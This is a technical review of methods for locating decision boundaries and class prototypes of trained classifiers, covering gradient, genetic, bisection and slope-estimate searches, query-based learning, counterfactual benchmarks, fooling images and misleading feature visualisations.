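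The gradient at (0.3, 0.3) is zero whatever the constant is, so the full method also widens the hidden units' S-shaped response curves until small changes in the input have a measurable effect. A ReLU network would need another way to restore the gradient, because ReLUs have no such width to adjust.

The second paper also tests how well a gradient alone predicts the nearest boundary point. Its 12-layer network distinguished ships from aeroplanes in small photographs, each described by 200 numbers. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the linearised estimate of the distance was about half the true value. For images further away, it could be a twentieth of the true value or less.

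Following the gradient until the class changed gave a distance that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point, but for 7% of the images the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. At least on a curved boundary like this one, it is therefore better to follow the gradient and check for a change of class than to rely on the formula's estimated distance.

On a 2017 laptop, finding a closest flip point took less than a second for an image and about five seconds for a census record that mixed numbers with categories. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) notes that the searches for different inputs can run in parallel, so covering a whole dataset is practical.

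A short distance to the closest flip point can reveal a doubtful decision even when the network gives it a high probability. One network in the first paper read a handwritten 8 as a 3 with a probability of 98%. The closest flip point towards 8 was 0.16 away, and the next closest, towards 5, was 0.56 away. On a breast cancer dataset, the average distance was 0.022 for the network's mistakes and 0.103 for its correct decisions, although the network gave every mistake a probability of at least 97.4%. The test set contained only about six mistakes, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

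A single flip point is harder to interpret when several inputs change together. For one person whom a network placed in the high-income group, the closest flip point had a different race, type of employer and marital status, slightly shorter working hours and different capital gains and losses. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that race influenced the decision, but the six changes reach the boundary together, so they don't isolate the effect of race. The method allows a second search with race held fixed, which would be more informative. The closest flip point also depends on how the experimenter scales the inputs, since the scaling determines whether a change of race counts as larger or smaller than a change in working hours.

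### Boundary points as training queries

Early work used boundary search to choose new training examples. Hwang, Atlas and Marks (1990), in *Neural Network Research at the University of Washington*, explain why random examples become less useful as training goes on. Suppose a classifier must learn a single threshold between 0 and 1. A new random example helps only if it falls between the highest example labeled 0 and the lowest labeled 1. This gap shrinks to about 1/N after N examples, so most later examples fall outside it and add no information.

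Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1991), in *Query-based learning applied to partially trained multilayer perceptrons*, put the new examples near the network's current boundary instead. They partly trained a two-class network, then inverted it to find boundary points, which are inputs that give an output of one half. At each point they calculated the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes, and used the point and its gradient to generate a pair of new inputs. An oracle, meaning any source of correct labels, such as a simulator or a human expert, labelled each pair, and they added it to the training data. They applied the method to judging whether a power system was in a secure state, and report that it can greatly reduce the number of training examples compared with random sampling.

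Pairs are also useful for rule learning, because the label at an exact tie depends on rounding or on the program's tie-breaking rule. For instance, a short step in each direction along the gradient from (0.625, 0.625) gives (0.61, 0.61) in class 0 and (0.64, 0.64) in class 1, and a rule learner can use the two points to locate the boundary. For rule extraction, however, the labels must come from the network, not an oracle.

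Saad, Choi and colleagues (2003), in *Query-Based Learning for Aerospace Applications*, applied inversion to a problem where correct labels were slow to compute. They wanted a network that could instantly show a fighter pilot whether it was safe to eject. Safety depended on eight flight parameters: pitch, roll, flight path angle, three rotation rates, altitude and speed. A simulator could label each case correctly but took about four seconds, so labelling a reasonably fine grid over all eight parameters would have taken about 35 years.

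Saad and colleagues first trained a small network with five hidden units on random cases and stopped early, within 100 passes through the data. They then froze the weights and searched from random starts for inputs on the network's decision boundary. The simulator labelled these inputs, and training continued on the old and new cases together.

To compare this with ordinary sampling, they fixed the three rotation rates at zero, leaving five parameters. In five runs, each with 3,300 random training cases, adding the boundary queries improved the network's test performance by 19% on average. Training on 73,712 random cases without queries improved test performance by only about 6% over the 3,300-case networks. With all eight parameters and 3,000 random training cases, queries improved performance by 14% on average. In another run, which began with only 100 random cases, one round of queries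 cut the test error by 67%, and a second round brought the total reduction to 72%.

Some of these gains may come from having more labelled cases, since the queries were added to the original data. The result with 73,712 cases suggests that the number of cases alone does not explain the improvement, although the 19% and 6% figures come from different test sets. The 67% reduction is less informative, because almost any sensible addition should help a network trained on only 100 cases.

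Saad and colleagues also used the simulator's labels to target the most dangerous kind of error, classifying an unsafe ejection as safe. In one experiment, 234 of the 595 boundary points were unsafe. Adding only those points reduced the number of these errors but somewhat increased the total number of errors.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary later found a similar advantage for real images near the boundary. They trained a new network on the 9,463 handwritten digits closest to their flip points, and it reached 97.9% accuracy. Random sets of the same size gave 96.2% on average, and the digits furthest from the boundary gave 90.6%.

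### Deep networks

All three procedures work with any number of layers, because backpropagation supplies the input gradient. With images, though, most boundary points look nothing like real images. One solution is to start from adversarial examples, which are real inputs changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. These usually lie past the boundary. In one of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's tests, a standard attack changed the predicted class of a ship image at a distance of 0.494, while the closest flip point was 0.178 away.

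*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) introduced DeepDIG, a method that approaches the decision boundary from both sides. It uses two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. The first learns to change an image of one class as little as possible while making the classifier assign it to a second class. The other learns to change the result just enough to return it to the original class. Both learn from gradients that pass through the fixed classifier. DeepDIG then repeatedly halves the line segment between the two altered images until it finds a point where the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than 0.0001.

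The halving fails if a midpoint falls into a third class. Karimi and colleagues compared DeepDIG with two simpler ways of choosing the endpoints: taking random real images from the two classes, and pairing each image with the one most similar in the classifier's internal features. The table shows how often each search succeeded on digits (1s and 2s) and photographs (automobiles and birds).

| Classifier | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Most similar pairs |
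|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| Digits, fully connected | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| Photographs, ResNet | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| Photographs, GoogLeNet | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

More than 85% of the searches between random pairs of photographs ran into a third class. Real classifiers therefore have the same problem as the one-input example with classes A, B and C. DeepDIG reduces it mainly by starting with endpoints that are closer together, but more than a quarter of its searches on photographs still failed.

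*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) uses boundary searches to measure the boundary as a whole. The method draws random inputs and moves every value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss for the current class. The share of inputs that change class gives an estimate of how much boundary is nearby. In the example network, a move of 0.03 takes (0.6, 0.6) across the boundary to (0.63, 0.63). On three small-image datasets, convolutional networks with less boundary were more accurate, but the pattern was less consistent for fully connected networks.

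Flat regions also cause problems for gradient search. When Burfitt and colleagues trained networks well beyond the best test loss, the gradient at inputs far from the boundary was often so small that the computer rounded it to zero. They advise using a different search method in such regions. The problem is easy to overlook because an input that fails to move looks the same as one that is far from any boundary, so the boundary seems smaller than it is.

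A search for boundary points should aim directly for equal scores rather than look for the steepest inputs, since steepness need not peak at the boundary. Training can make steepness a better guide. Panahi and colleagues fine-tuned a network to concentrate its hidden layers' sensitivity to small input changes near the boundary, and about 99.9% of the test inputs they assessed then had no higher sensitivity than the matching boundary points. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

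### Uneven coverage

A thousand successful searches can still leave large parts of the boundary without any points. Covering the input space with a grid of 100 values per input would take 10,000 points for two inputs and 10 million billion for eight, so in practice the starting points largely determine which parts of the boundary the searches reach. Burfitt and colleagues propose measuring three regions separately: the whole input space, the neighbourhood of the training data, and the neighbourhood of points between the classes. Searches that start from real data find the parts of the boundary that matter for similar inputs, but give little information about the rest.

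Evenly spread starting points can still lead to unevenly spread boundary points. In the example network, the boundary has corners at (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.75), and one of these corners is the nearest boundary point for about 13% of all inputs in class 1. A search that always found the nearest point would therefore return these two corners many times, but would return any other boundary point for only a few starts at most.

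Curved boundaries make the gaps more serious. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew straight lines between pairs of flip points in the ship and aeroplane network. The probability would have stayed at 0.5 along each line if the boundary were flat, but it often moved well away from that value. Some lines between two real images also crossed the boundary several times, so a search that stops at one crossing can miss the others. Removing near-duplicate points does not fill the gaps. Jensen, El-Sharkawi and Marks (1999), in *Power System Security Boundary Enhancement Using Evolutionary-Based Query Learning*, instead used an evolutionary algorithm to spread points evenly along the boundary before sending them to a simulator.

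## Genetic search when gradients are missing or uninformative

### Models without a usable gradient

Ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests, have no useful input gradient. Each tree divides the input space into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output, so the combined output changes in steps, with a gradient of zero on each step and no defined gradient at the edges. Categorical inputs have no gradient either. In other cases, the gradient exists but the user cannot access it. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, give the example of a bank that uses another company's model to approve loans and can only submit applications and read the answers. A gradient can also be available but zero, as it is in the lower-left quarter of the example network's input space.

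Genetic search needs only the model's outputs. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) discusses searches for the smallest change that alters a decision. For this task, evolutionary methods, which include genetic search, are common with tree-based models and are the most popular choice for categorical inputs. They usually find a change that alters the decision but cannot guarantee that it is the smallest.

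Genetic search still needs outputs that vary. If the model returns only a class label, every input outside the target class scores the same, so the search has no basis for selection. Flat regions cause the same problem. Genetic search escapes them mainly because its starting population covers more of the input space than a single starting point, and gradient search gets the same benefit from several random starts. If the output varied in only a millionth of the input space, genetic search would do no better than random guessing until it reached that part.

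### The genetic algorithm

Reed and Marks (1992) describe the basic algorithm in *Genetic Algorithms and Neural Networks*. They were mostly interested in designing networks, but the same steps can search the inputs of a trained network. The version below adapts these steps to inputs that mix numbers and categories.

1. Encode each candidate as a list with one entry per input. A numeric entry holds a number and a categorical entry holds the name of one option, as in (41 years, 32,000 dollars, married).
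2. Create an initial population of N candidates, either at random within the allowed ranges or from real inputs.
3. Query the model on each candidate and calculate its fitness, the number that ranks the candidates.
4. Select parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
5. Pair the parents, cut both lists at the same random place and swap the tails (crossover). Reed and Marks suggest doing this for 60% to 90% of pairs and copying the rest unchanged.
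6. Mutate a few entries. A numeric entry changes by a small random amount and stays within its range, while a categorical entry switches to another option.
7. Return to step 3 until a candidate reaches the target or the query budget runs out.

Every categorical entry names a real option throughout, so this search doesn't need the rounding step that Williams used for letters.

Reed and Marks encode each candidate solution as a string of bits. In one example, they maximise 64 - (x - 7)² over the whole numbers from 0 to 15, using four candidates of four bits each. The initial scores are 0, 28, 60 and 63. After one generation they are 39, 63, 64 and 64, and 64 is the maximum. Bits are less convenient for inputs such as age or income, because flipping the first bit changes the number by half its range, while flipping the last barely changes it.

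The basic algorithm replaces the whole population every generation, so it can lose its best candidate. One remedy is to let only the most successful candidates reproduce and to replace the least successful ones with the offspring.

### One crossover in the example network

Suppose the search is looking for a prototype of class 1 and the population has four candidates. Fitness is the probability of class 1.

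| Candidate | Fitness | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.77 | 45% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.60 | 35% |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.23 | 13% |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.12 | 7% |

If the program pairs the top two and cuts between the inputs, the children are (0.9, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.1). The first child has a score of 3.6 and a probability of 0.97, which passes the 0.95 threshold for a prototype. The second has a probability of 0.12 and will probably leave no offspring. Gradient search from either parent would change only one input and stop at a probability of 0.88, so in this example crossover finds a prototype that gradient search from the same points cannot.

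Crossover works here because each input adds to the score separately, so combining two good halves gives a better whole. If the network chose class 1 only when exactly one input was high, the same two parents would be good but both their children would be bad. Reed and Marks note that crossover on bit strings tends to break up combinations whose parts lie far apart, so it helps to put related entries next to each other.

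Selection also weakens as the search succeeds. Once every candidate has a probability between 0.97 and 0.99, the best has almost no advantage over the worst. Reed and Marks recommend rescaling the fitness values so that a candidate of average fitness has one expected offspring and the best has between 1.2 and 2, at least in populations of 50 to 100.

### Fitness for prototypes and for boundary points

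For prototypes, the simplest fitness is the probability of the target class:

F = p(class)

For boundary points in a two-class network, fitness should be highest at a probability of 0.5:

F = 1 - 2|p - 0.5|

This is 1 at an exact tie and 0 when the network is certain. With more classes, the equivalent is 1 minus the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which avoids counting a tie between two classes when a third has a higher probability. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses a similar criterion to test image classifiers, searching for inputs where the classifier's confidence in different classes is balanced.

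Both fitness functions need an extra term for diversity. Under the prototype fitness, (1, 1) scores higher than every other input in the example network, so its descendants gradually take over the population. Under the boundary fitness, every point on the boundary scores exactly 1, but the first candidate to get there produces more offspring than the rest. Within a few generations, most of the population may be near-copies of it, and a rule learner would then receive many versions of the same point.

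A simple remedy is to reward distance from the nearest other candidate, D, with a weight w chosen by the experimenter:

prototypes: F = min(p, 0.95) + wD

boundary points: F = 1 - 2|p - 0.5| + wD

The cap at 0.95 removes the advantage of (1, 1) over other acceptable prototypes. If the weight is too large, candidates gain more fitness from being far apart than from producing a confident or undecided output, and the program has to discard many of them at the end.

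Crossover is much less useful for boundary points. The inputs (0.75, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.75) both lie on the boundary, but swapping their second coordinates produces (0.75, 0.75) and (0.3, 0.3), which lie off it, with network output probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

A tree-based model's probabilities can jump from 0.3 to 0.7 without taking any value in between. In that case, no input falls within a tolerance of 0.49 to 0.51, however long the search runs. It makes more sense to search for two nearby inputs that the model assigns to different classes.

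### Spreading points evenly over a surface

Reed and Marks (1995), in *An evolutionary algorithm for function inversion and boundary marking*, introduced a method for spreading points evenly over a surface f(x) = c, where f is the function under study and c is a chosen output. With f as the probability of class 1 and c as 0.5, the surface is the decision boundary. Jensen and colleagues applied the method to a network that judged the security of a power system, giving each candidate x the following value:

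F = |f(x) - c| + 1/D

Here D is the average distance from x to its nearest neighbours in the population. Lower values are better, so a good candidate is close to the surface and far from the others. The algorithm starts from random points and repeats four steps:

1. Rank the candidates by F.
2. Delete the M worst.
3. Choose M parents from the rest, favouring the better ones, and create one new candidate from each by adding small random amounts to its inputs.
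4. Adjust each new candidate so that it is physically possible, in this case by solving the equations for power flow.

Jensen and colleagues used 100 candidates, replaced 20 at a time and drew the random changes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. Leaving out crossover kept the search near the boundary and made it converge faster.

To see how the points spread out, suppose two candidates in the example network lie on the boundary at (0.75, 0.10) and (0.75, 0.12), and a third lies just off it at (0.3, 0.76), where the probability is 0.52. If D is the distance to the nearest neighbour and 1/D is multiplied by 0.001, the first two each have an F of 0.05 because they are only 0.02 apart. The third has an F of about 0.02, so it survives even though it is farther from the boundary. Once the program deletes one of the first two, the other's F falls close to zero because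 it no longer has a close neighbour.

The factor of 0.001 is an addition to the formula, but something like it is essential for this network. The boundary is about 1.35 long, so if 100 points lay evenly along it, the average distance to three neighbours would be about 0.018 and 1/D would be about 55, while |f(x) - c| never exceeds 0.5. Without the factor, candidates would score better by leaving the boundary and spreading over the whole square. In the power-system study, the distances between neighbours ran from about 20 to 140, so 1/D stayed at or below 0.05 and did not cause this problem.

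A population finds many solutions at once because its members compete for space. A candidate on an empty stretch of boundary survives and produces offspring nearby, while one on a crowded stretch disappears. Separate gradient searches don't compete this way, so a hundred of them can all end in the same part of the boundary. In their survey of inversion methods, Jensen and colleagues also report that evolutionary procedures find numerous inversion points simultaneously.

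The power-system network had 12 inputs and 436 training cases. Jensen and colleagues checked the points with a simulator, added those with large errors to the training data and retrained the network, ending with 1,177 cases. The test error fell from 0.113 to 0.062. On a two-dimensional slice, the error in the position of the boundary fell from 48.5 to 10.1. The training set nearly tripled, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from spreading the points and how much came from having more data.

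Kassabalidis, El-Sharkawi and colleagues (2002), in *Dynamic Security Border Identification Using Enhanced Particle Swarm Optimization*, more directly tested the effect of spreading. Their method uses particle swarms, in which candidates moving through the input space are drawn towards their own best point so far and the group's best. They used a separate swarm of 20 candidates to search for each boundary point of a ten-input network.

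When the swarms searched only for the boundary, increasing the number of points from 5,000 to 20,000 packed them more densely but left the average distance between them unchanged, so the extra points covered no new area. When a penalty was added for closeness to points already found, 5,000 points spread more evenly and over a larger area, but lay slightly further from the boundary. To limit this side effect, Kassabalidis and colleagues weighted the penalty so that it never exceeded 1% of the target output.

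They also propose checking coverage by querying the network halfway between neighbouring boundary points. In the example network, (0.75, 0.4) and (0.65, 0.6) are both on the boundary, but their midpoint, (0.7, 0.5), has a probability of 0.40 because the boundary has a corner between them.

Newer methods also compare candidates with earlier test inputs. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes DeepJanus, a genetic search for the edge of the region where a deep-learning system fails. Its fitness function favours candidates far from an archive of previous test inputs, and it replaces some weaker candidates with newly generated ones to keep the search exploring. The paper's own method borrows the idea of an archive to find varied failures in applications built on language models. Genetic search also supplies points to rule learners. *Local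 Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) runs it twice around a single input, once to find neighbours in the same class and once to find neighbours in another. Saad and Wunsch present both gradient and evolutionary searches for HYPINV in *Neural network explanation using inversion*.

### Bisection

DeepDIG uses bisection, or repeated halving, between its two altered images. Bisection can work from class labels alone by keeping, at each step, the half whose ends are in different classes. The table shows a search between (0.3, 0.3), in class 0, and (1, 1), in class 1. The two inputs are equal along this line, so one number describes each end of an interval.

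| Query | Midpoint | Class | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.650, 0.650) | 1 | 0.300 to 0.650 |
| 2 | (0.475, 0.475) | 0 | 0.475 to 0.650 |
| 3 | (0.563, 0.563) | 0 | 0.563 to 0.650 |
| 4 | (0.606, 0.606) | 0 | 0.606 to 0.650 |
| 5 | (0.628, 0.628) | 1 | 0.606 to 0.628 |
| 6 | (0.617, 0.617) | 0 | 0.617 to 0.628 |
| 7 | (0.623, 0.623) | 0 | 0.623 to 0.628 |

The true boundary is at 0.625. The search reaches a point with a probability of 0.491 after nine queries, including the two that established the classes of the endpoints. It starts in the flat region where gradient search cannot move, and it ends with one input on each side of the boundary, a pair that a rule learner can use.

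A variant of bisection can handle categorical features, which have no midpoint. If two inputs of different classes differ in eight such features, the program can turn the first input into the second by changing one feature at a time in a fixed order. It then needs three queries to find a single change that switches the class, because each query halves the part of the sequence left to search.

The method needs a pair of endpoints with different labels. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019) draws random inputs until two in a row have different labels, then bisects between them and keeps the midpoints as labelled data. Half of the final sample comes from this boundary search, and the other half is random, to keep the sample balanced across the input space. In the example network, about half of all random pairs have different classes. But if a class occupies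 a thousandth of the input space, finding one member at random takes about a thousand queries on average, and starting from a real example takes fewer.

When a model's answers are noisy, a single wrong one can make bisection discard the half that contains the boundary. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) allows for models that can give different answers to the same query. It locates a two-dimensional boundary only to within a band of chosen width, with sampled points on both sides.

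### Estimated slopes

If a model returns probabilities or scores but no gradient, a program can estimate the gradient from score differences between nearby points. At (0.6, 0.6) the example network's score is -0.4. At (0.61, 0.6) it is -0.32, so the slope for x1 is 0.08 / 0.01 = 8. One more query gives the slope for x2, and the search can then take the same steps as gradient search. If a two-class model reports only the probability p, the program can recover the score as the natural logarithm of p/(1 - p), provided p is given to enough decimal places.

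Each estimate takes one query for the current input and one for each input variable, which makes three queries here but 785 for an image of 784 pixels. On a random forest, a very small change to a variable usually leaves the output unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero. A larger change can alter the output and give a usable direction.

*Genos* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate that needs less computation to extract rules from detectors of network attacks. These detectors learn only from harmless traffic. They score how normal each new connection looks and raise an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. Genos divides the harmless training data into groups with similar scores and draws a box around the data in each group. It then searches outwards from each face of the box for the point where the detector would raise an alarm.

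The search places points on the face, queries several random neighbours just outside it, and keeps those with the lowest scores. For each pair of old and new points, it divides the difference in score by the difference in each input. It then starts from the midpoint and moves every input by the same fixed amount in the direction that should lower the score. If the search reaches an alarm, that position becomes a limit in the rule. If the score has barely changed after the maximum number of steps, the rule places no limit on that input.

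This estimate can be wrong for individual inputs. In the example network, the score is -1.2 at (0.6, 0.3) and -0.4 at (0.7, 0.2). Dividing the difference of 0.8 by each input's change gives slopes of 8 and -8, but the true slopes are 8 and 0. The formula attributes the increase to x2 as well, although all of it came from x1. Genos uses only the signs of the slopes, so its step moves every input towards the lower-scoring of the two points. This is a reasonable way to lower the score, but it doesn't show which inputs affect it.

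Li and colleagues tested Genos on four types of detector, including an isolation forest, which is built from trees. Genos reached 97.79% fidelity with fewer than 30 rules per detector. Three competing methods had lower fidelity, but like Genos they learned only from harmless traffic, which disadvantages methods designed for labelled examples of every class. The results also depend on the grouping and the boxes, so they don't show how much the estimated slopes contributed.

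### Queries, dimension and repeatability

Guerrero and Rojas measured how many queries several methods need to find a counterfactual, meaning the nearest input that the model places in the other class. Their own method, ACE, fits a Gaussian process to the labels collected so far, which predicts the output at untried inputs and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. ACE then queries the input with the largest expected improvement in a loss that combines distance from the starting input with |f(x) - 0.5|, where f is the predicted probability.

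The experiments compared ACE with three other methods: BayCon, a similar earlier method; MOC, a genetic search; and Growing Spheres, which samples at random in ever wider shells around the input. Each method searched from the same input 100 times with different random seeds. The model was a random forest. The table gives average results for one input from a diabetes dataset, where all features are numeric, and one from a tic-tac-toe dataset, where all are categorical.

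| Method | Diabetes: queries | Diabetes: distance | Diabetes: success | Tic-tac-toe: queries | Tic-tac-toe: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 71 | 34.1 | 100% | 67 | 100% |
| BayCon | 1,211 | 37.1 | 100% | 1,526 | 100% |
| MOC (genetic) | 2,038 | 59.0 | 98% | 304 | 21% |
| Growing Spheres | 28,013 | 5.5 | 100% | 890,111 | 11% |

ACE needs the fewest queries. Guerrero and Rojas describe the distances from Growing Spheres as "slightly better", but for the diabetes input, Growing Spheres found a point about six times closer than ACE did. ACE is also designed to change few features and stay near real data, which may explain part of the difference. Still, anyone who used ACE's result to judge how close this decision was to changing would greatly overestimate the distance.

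The genetic search did worst on categorical data, which is surprising because people often choose evolutionary methods for such data. On another all-categorical dataset, about nursery-school applications, it failed in all 100 runs and stopped after 220 queries each time. This suggests that its settings ended the search too early, so the result is weak evidence against genetic search in general.

The figures are also for finding a single best counterfactual, whereas a rule learner needs many points. A genetic search that starts with 100 candidates and replaces 20 in each of 50 rounds uses 1,100 queries. If all 100 final candidates end up on the boundary, that is 11 queries per point, close to the nine that bisection needed above. ACE would have to run again for each new starting input.

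Published query counts are hard to compare across papers. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note in *CEL* that studies of counterfactual methods often use different data splits, models and measures, and they provide a common benchmark. The comparison by Guerrero and Rojas also omits plain bisection, as well as gradient search, which a random forest doesn't allow.

Adding inputs slows random mutation much more than it slows bisection or computing a gradient. A gradient takes one forward and one backward pass whether there are two inputs or 784. If every input runs from 0 to 1, bisection locates a crossing to within 0.001 along the longest diagonal in 11 halvings with two inputs and 15 with 784. In random mutation, only the part of a step that lies along the gradient changes the score, to a first approximation. With d inputs this part is typically 1/√d of the step's length, or about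 a twenty-eighth with 784 inputs, and half of the steps change the score in the wrong direction.

One solution is to search over fewer input variables. Kassabalidis and colleagues cut theirs from 102 to ten before training the network. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* notes that confining the search to the region between an input's class and one rival class usually saves queries in high-dimensional spaces. ACE used 59 queries to find a change that turned a handwritten 8 into a 9, starting from a simplified version of the image data. But the classifier labeled the result a 9 with high confidence, so this counterfactual lay some way past the boundary.

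A population with a diversity term has an advantage in coverage because it can move points into gaps, whereas bisection and gradient search depend on the endpoints or starting points the experimenter chooses. With all of these methods, the number of points needed grows rapidly as inputs are added. With ten inputs, Kassabalidis and colleagues needed 1,600 seconds to find 5,000 points on a desktop computer of the time.

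Genetic search depends on random numbers, so it can return different points from the same start and settings, whereas bisection and gradient search return the same point. In the diabetes test, MOC used an average of 2,038 queries, with a standard deviation of 1,065, and the distance averaged 59.0, with a standard deviation of 18.5. ACE varied too, with a standard deviation of 14.3 around 34.1. Recording the random seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the points representative. Before trusting rules learned from such points, an experimenter should repeat the search with several seeds and check whether the rules change.

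## Whether the found inputs resemble real members of the class

A search accepts any input for which the network's output meets the target, even if nothing like that input occurs in practice. Training fits the network's outputs to the training examples, but the network also assigns a class to inputs unlike those examples, often with high confidence.

### Confidence far from the data

Suppose the real class 1 examples for the two-input network form two equal groups, near (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), and the class 0 examples lie near (0.3, 0.3). The network classifies all three groups correctly and gives the class 1 examples a probability of about 0.77. Its highest probability, 0.9975, is at (1, 1), where there are no examples. An input with only one value above 0.5 can't get a probability above 0.88, so a prototype threshold of 0.95 rejects every real member of class 1 and accepts only inputs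 unlike any of them.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such predictions are close to unavoidable for ReLU networks if inputs are unbounded. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and the class scores change linearly with the input within each one. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region and stays there. The gap between the highest score and the others then grows steadily, and the probability of the top class approaches 1. In the example network, the score is 6 at (1, 1) and 22 at (2, 2), where the probability of class 0 is below one in a billion.

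The theorem assumes that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same region. The example network breaks this assumption where both inputs are below 0.5, so the probability of class 0 stays at 0.88 however far the inputs fall. Hein and colleagues consider such exceptions very unlikely in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

Pixels have a limited range, so the theorem does not directly cover images. It also doesn't hold for some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks. Their hidden units respond only near stored training examples, so the networks give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

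### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that two well-known classifiers would label with high confidence. They had hoped the images would be recognisable. Their evolutionary algorithm kept the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random, and replaced the best image of any class for which the new version scored higher.

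They represented the images in two ways. Storing every pixel separately produced images that looked like television static. Evolving a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its position produced regular patterns. The table shows the median confidence for the target class.

| Representation | Handwritten digits | Photographs (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pixels | 99.99% after 200 generations | 21.59% after 20,000 generations |
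| Regular patterns | 99.99% after 200 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

People would not have recognised most of the evolved images as members of the class. The network classified even images that looked like static with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the photograph classes. Gradient search also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence, so the problem is not specific to evolutionary search.

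Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier learns only what separates the classes from each other. The region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy, and an image needs only a few distinguishing features to fall deep inside that region. Their "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and their "starfish" combined the blue of water with the orange of the animal. Removing some copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. These images are poor examples of baseballs and starfish, but they are useful evidence of what the network responds to.

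Some fooling inputs get the same label from more than one network. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label as the first to 64% of the fooling photographs and 46% of the fooling digits. Between two different designs of photograph classifier, agreement was about 20%. Rules learned from such inputs may therefore describe both features that many networks learn from the same data and peculiarities of one network.

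"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" also reports attempts to fix the problem by retraining with an extra class for fooling images. For digits this failed even after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. For photographs, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same pattern-generating method into the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the images, so a search that uses another style could still fool it.

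The problem persists in more accurate networks. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* trains a generator to produce images that a classifier assigns to one class with full probability, whereas the earlier version targeted a mixture of classes. On digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs, the generator produced images that looked distinctly different from the training data, yet the classifiers labelled them with near-perfect confidence.

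*Inverting Neural Networks* reports similar results for transformers, a newer type of network. The tests used two image transformers adapted to recognize handwritten digits, with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%. For each digit, a root-finding algorithm started from a random image and found an input that the network classified as that digit with a probability of at least 0.9. These inputs looked like noise, and those for the more accurate network looked even more random.

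A second method in the same paper works backwards through a fully connected network one layer at a time, adding random changes at each layer that don't affect that layer's output. A single layer that turns 784 pixels into ten scores has at least 774 independent directions of change that leave the scores the same, so a huge variety of images can produce the same output. The images somewhat resembled digits when the network had one layer, but not when it had two or six.

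Both methods start from or add randomness and include nothing that favours realistic images, so the noise comes partly from the methods themselves. The results prove that such inputs exist, but not that every input the network classifies confidently is noise. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) generated images using CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Changing pixels directly gave noise, but building the image as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to 224 by 224 pixels, gave recognisable scenes for the same kind of target.

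### Different internal paths

An image can look right to a person and still activate the network differently from a real one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this for feature visualisations, which are images that a search produces to show what a part of a network responds to. They applied Olah and colleagues' method to the class outputs of Inception-V1, a photograph classifier.

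For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which compares the order of the units from strongest to weakest response. They rescaled it so that 1 means as similar as two real images of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two real images of different classes. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to real cats as a pizza or an aeroplane was. Similarity rose only in the last third.

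Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. A black-box rule learner uses only inputs and labels, so a label is not wrong just because the network processed the input in an unusual way. But the unusual processing is a reason to doubt that a rule fitted to synthetic inputs will apply to real ones, because the network may use different features to reach the same answer.

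They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading on purpose. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones. In simplified form, the altered feather unit A is:

B = max(0, D - kE)

C = max(0, F - k(1 - E))

A = B + C

Here k is a large constant. For a natural image, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. A search for the input that most activates A starts from noise, which E already classifies as synthetic, and ends with a picture of a doughnut, even though A still responds to feathers in real photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every class output in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

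A network can also be altered without adding a classifier. Visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than real images do, so this alteration adds units that become active only at those higher levels. In another network, it made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

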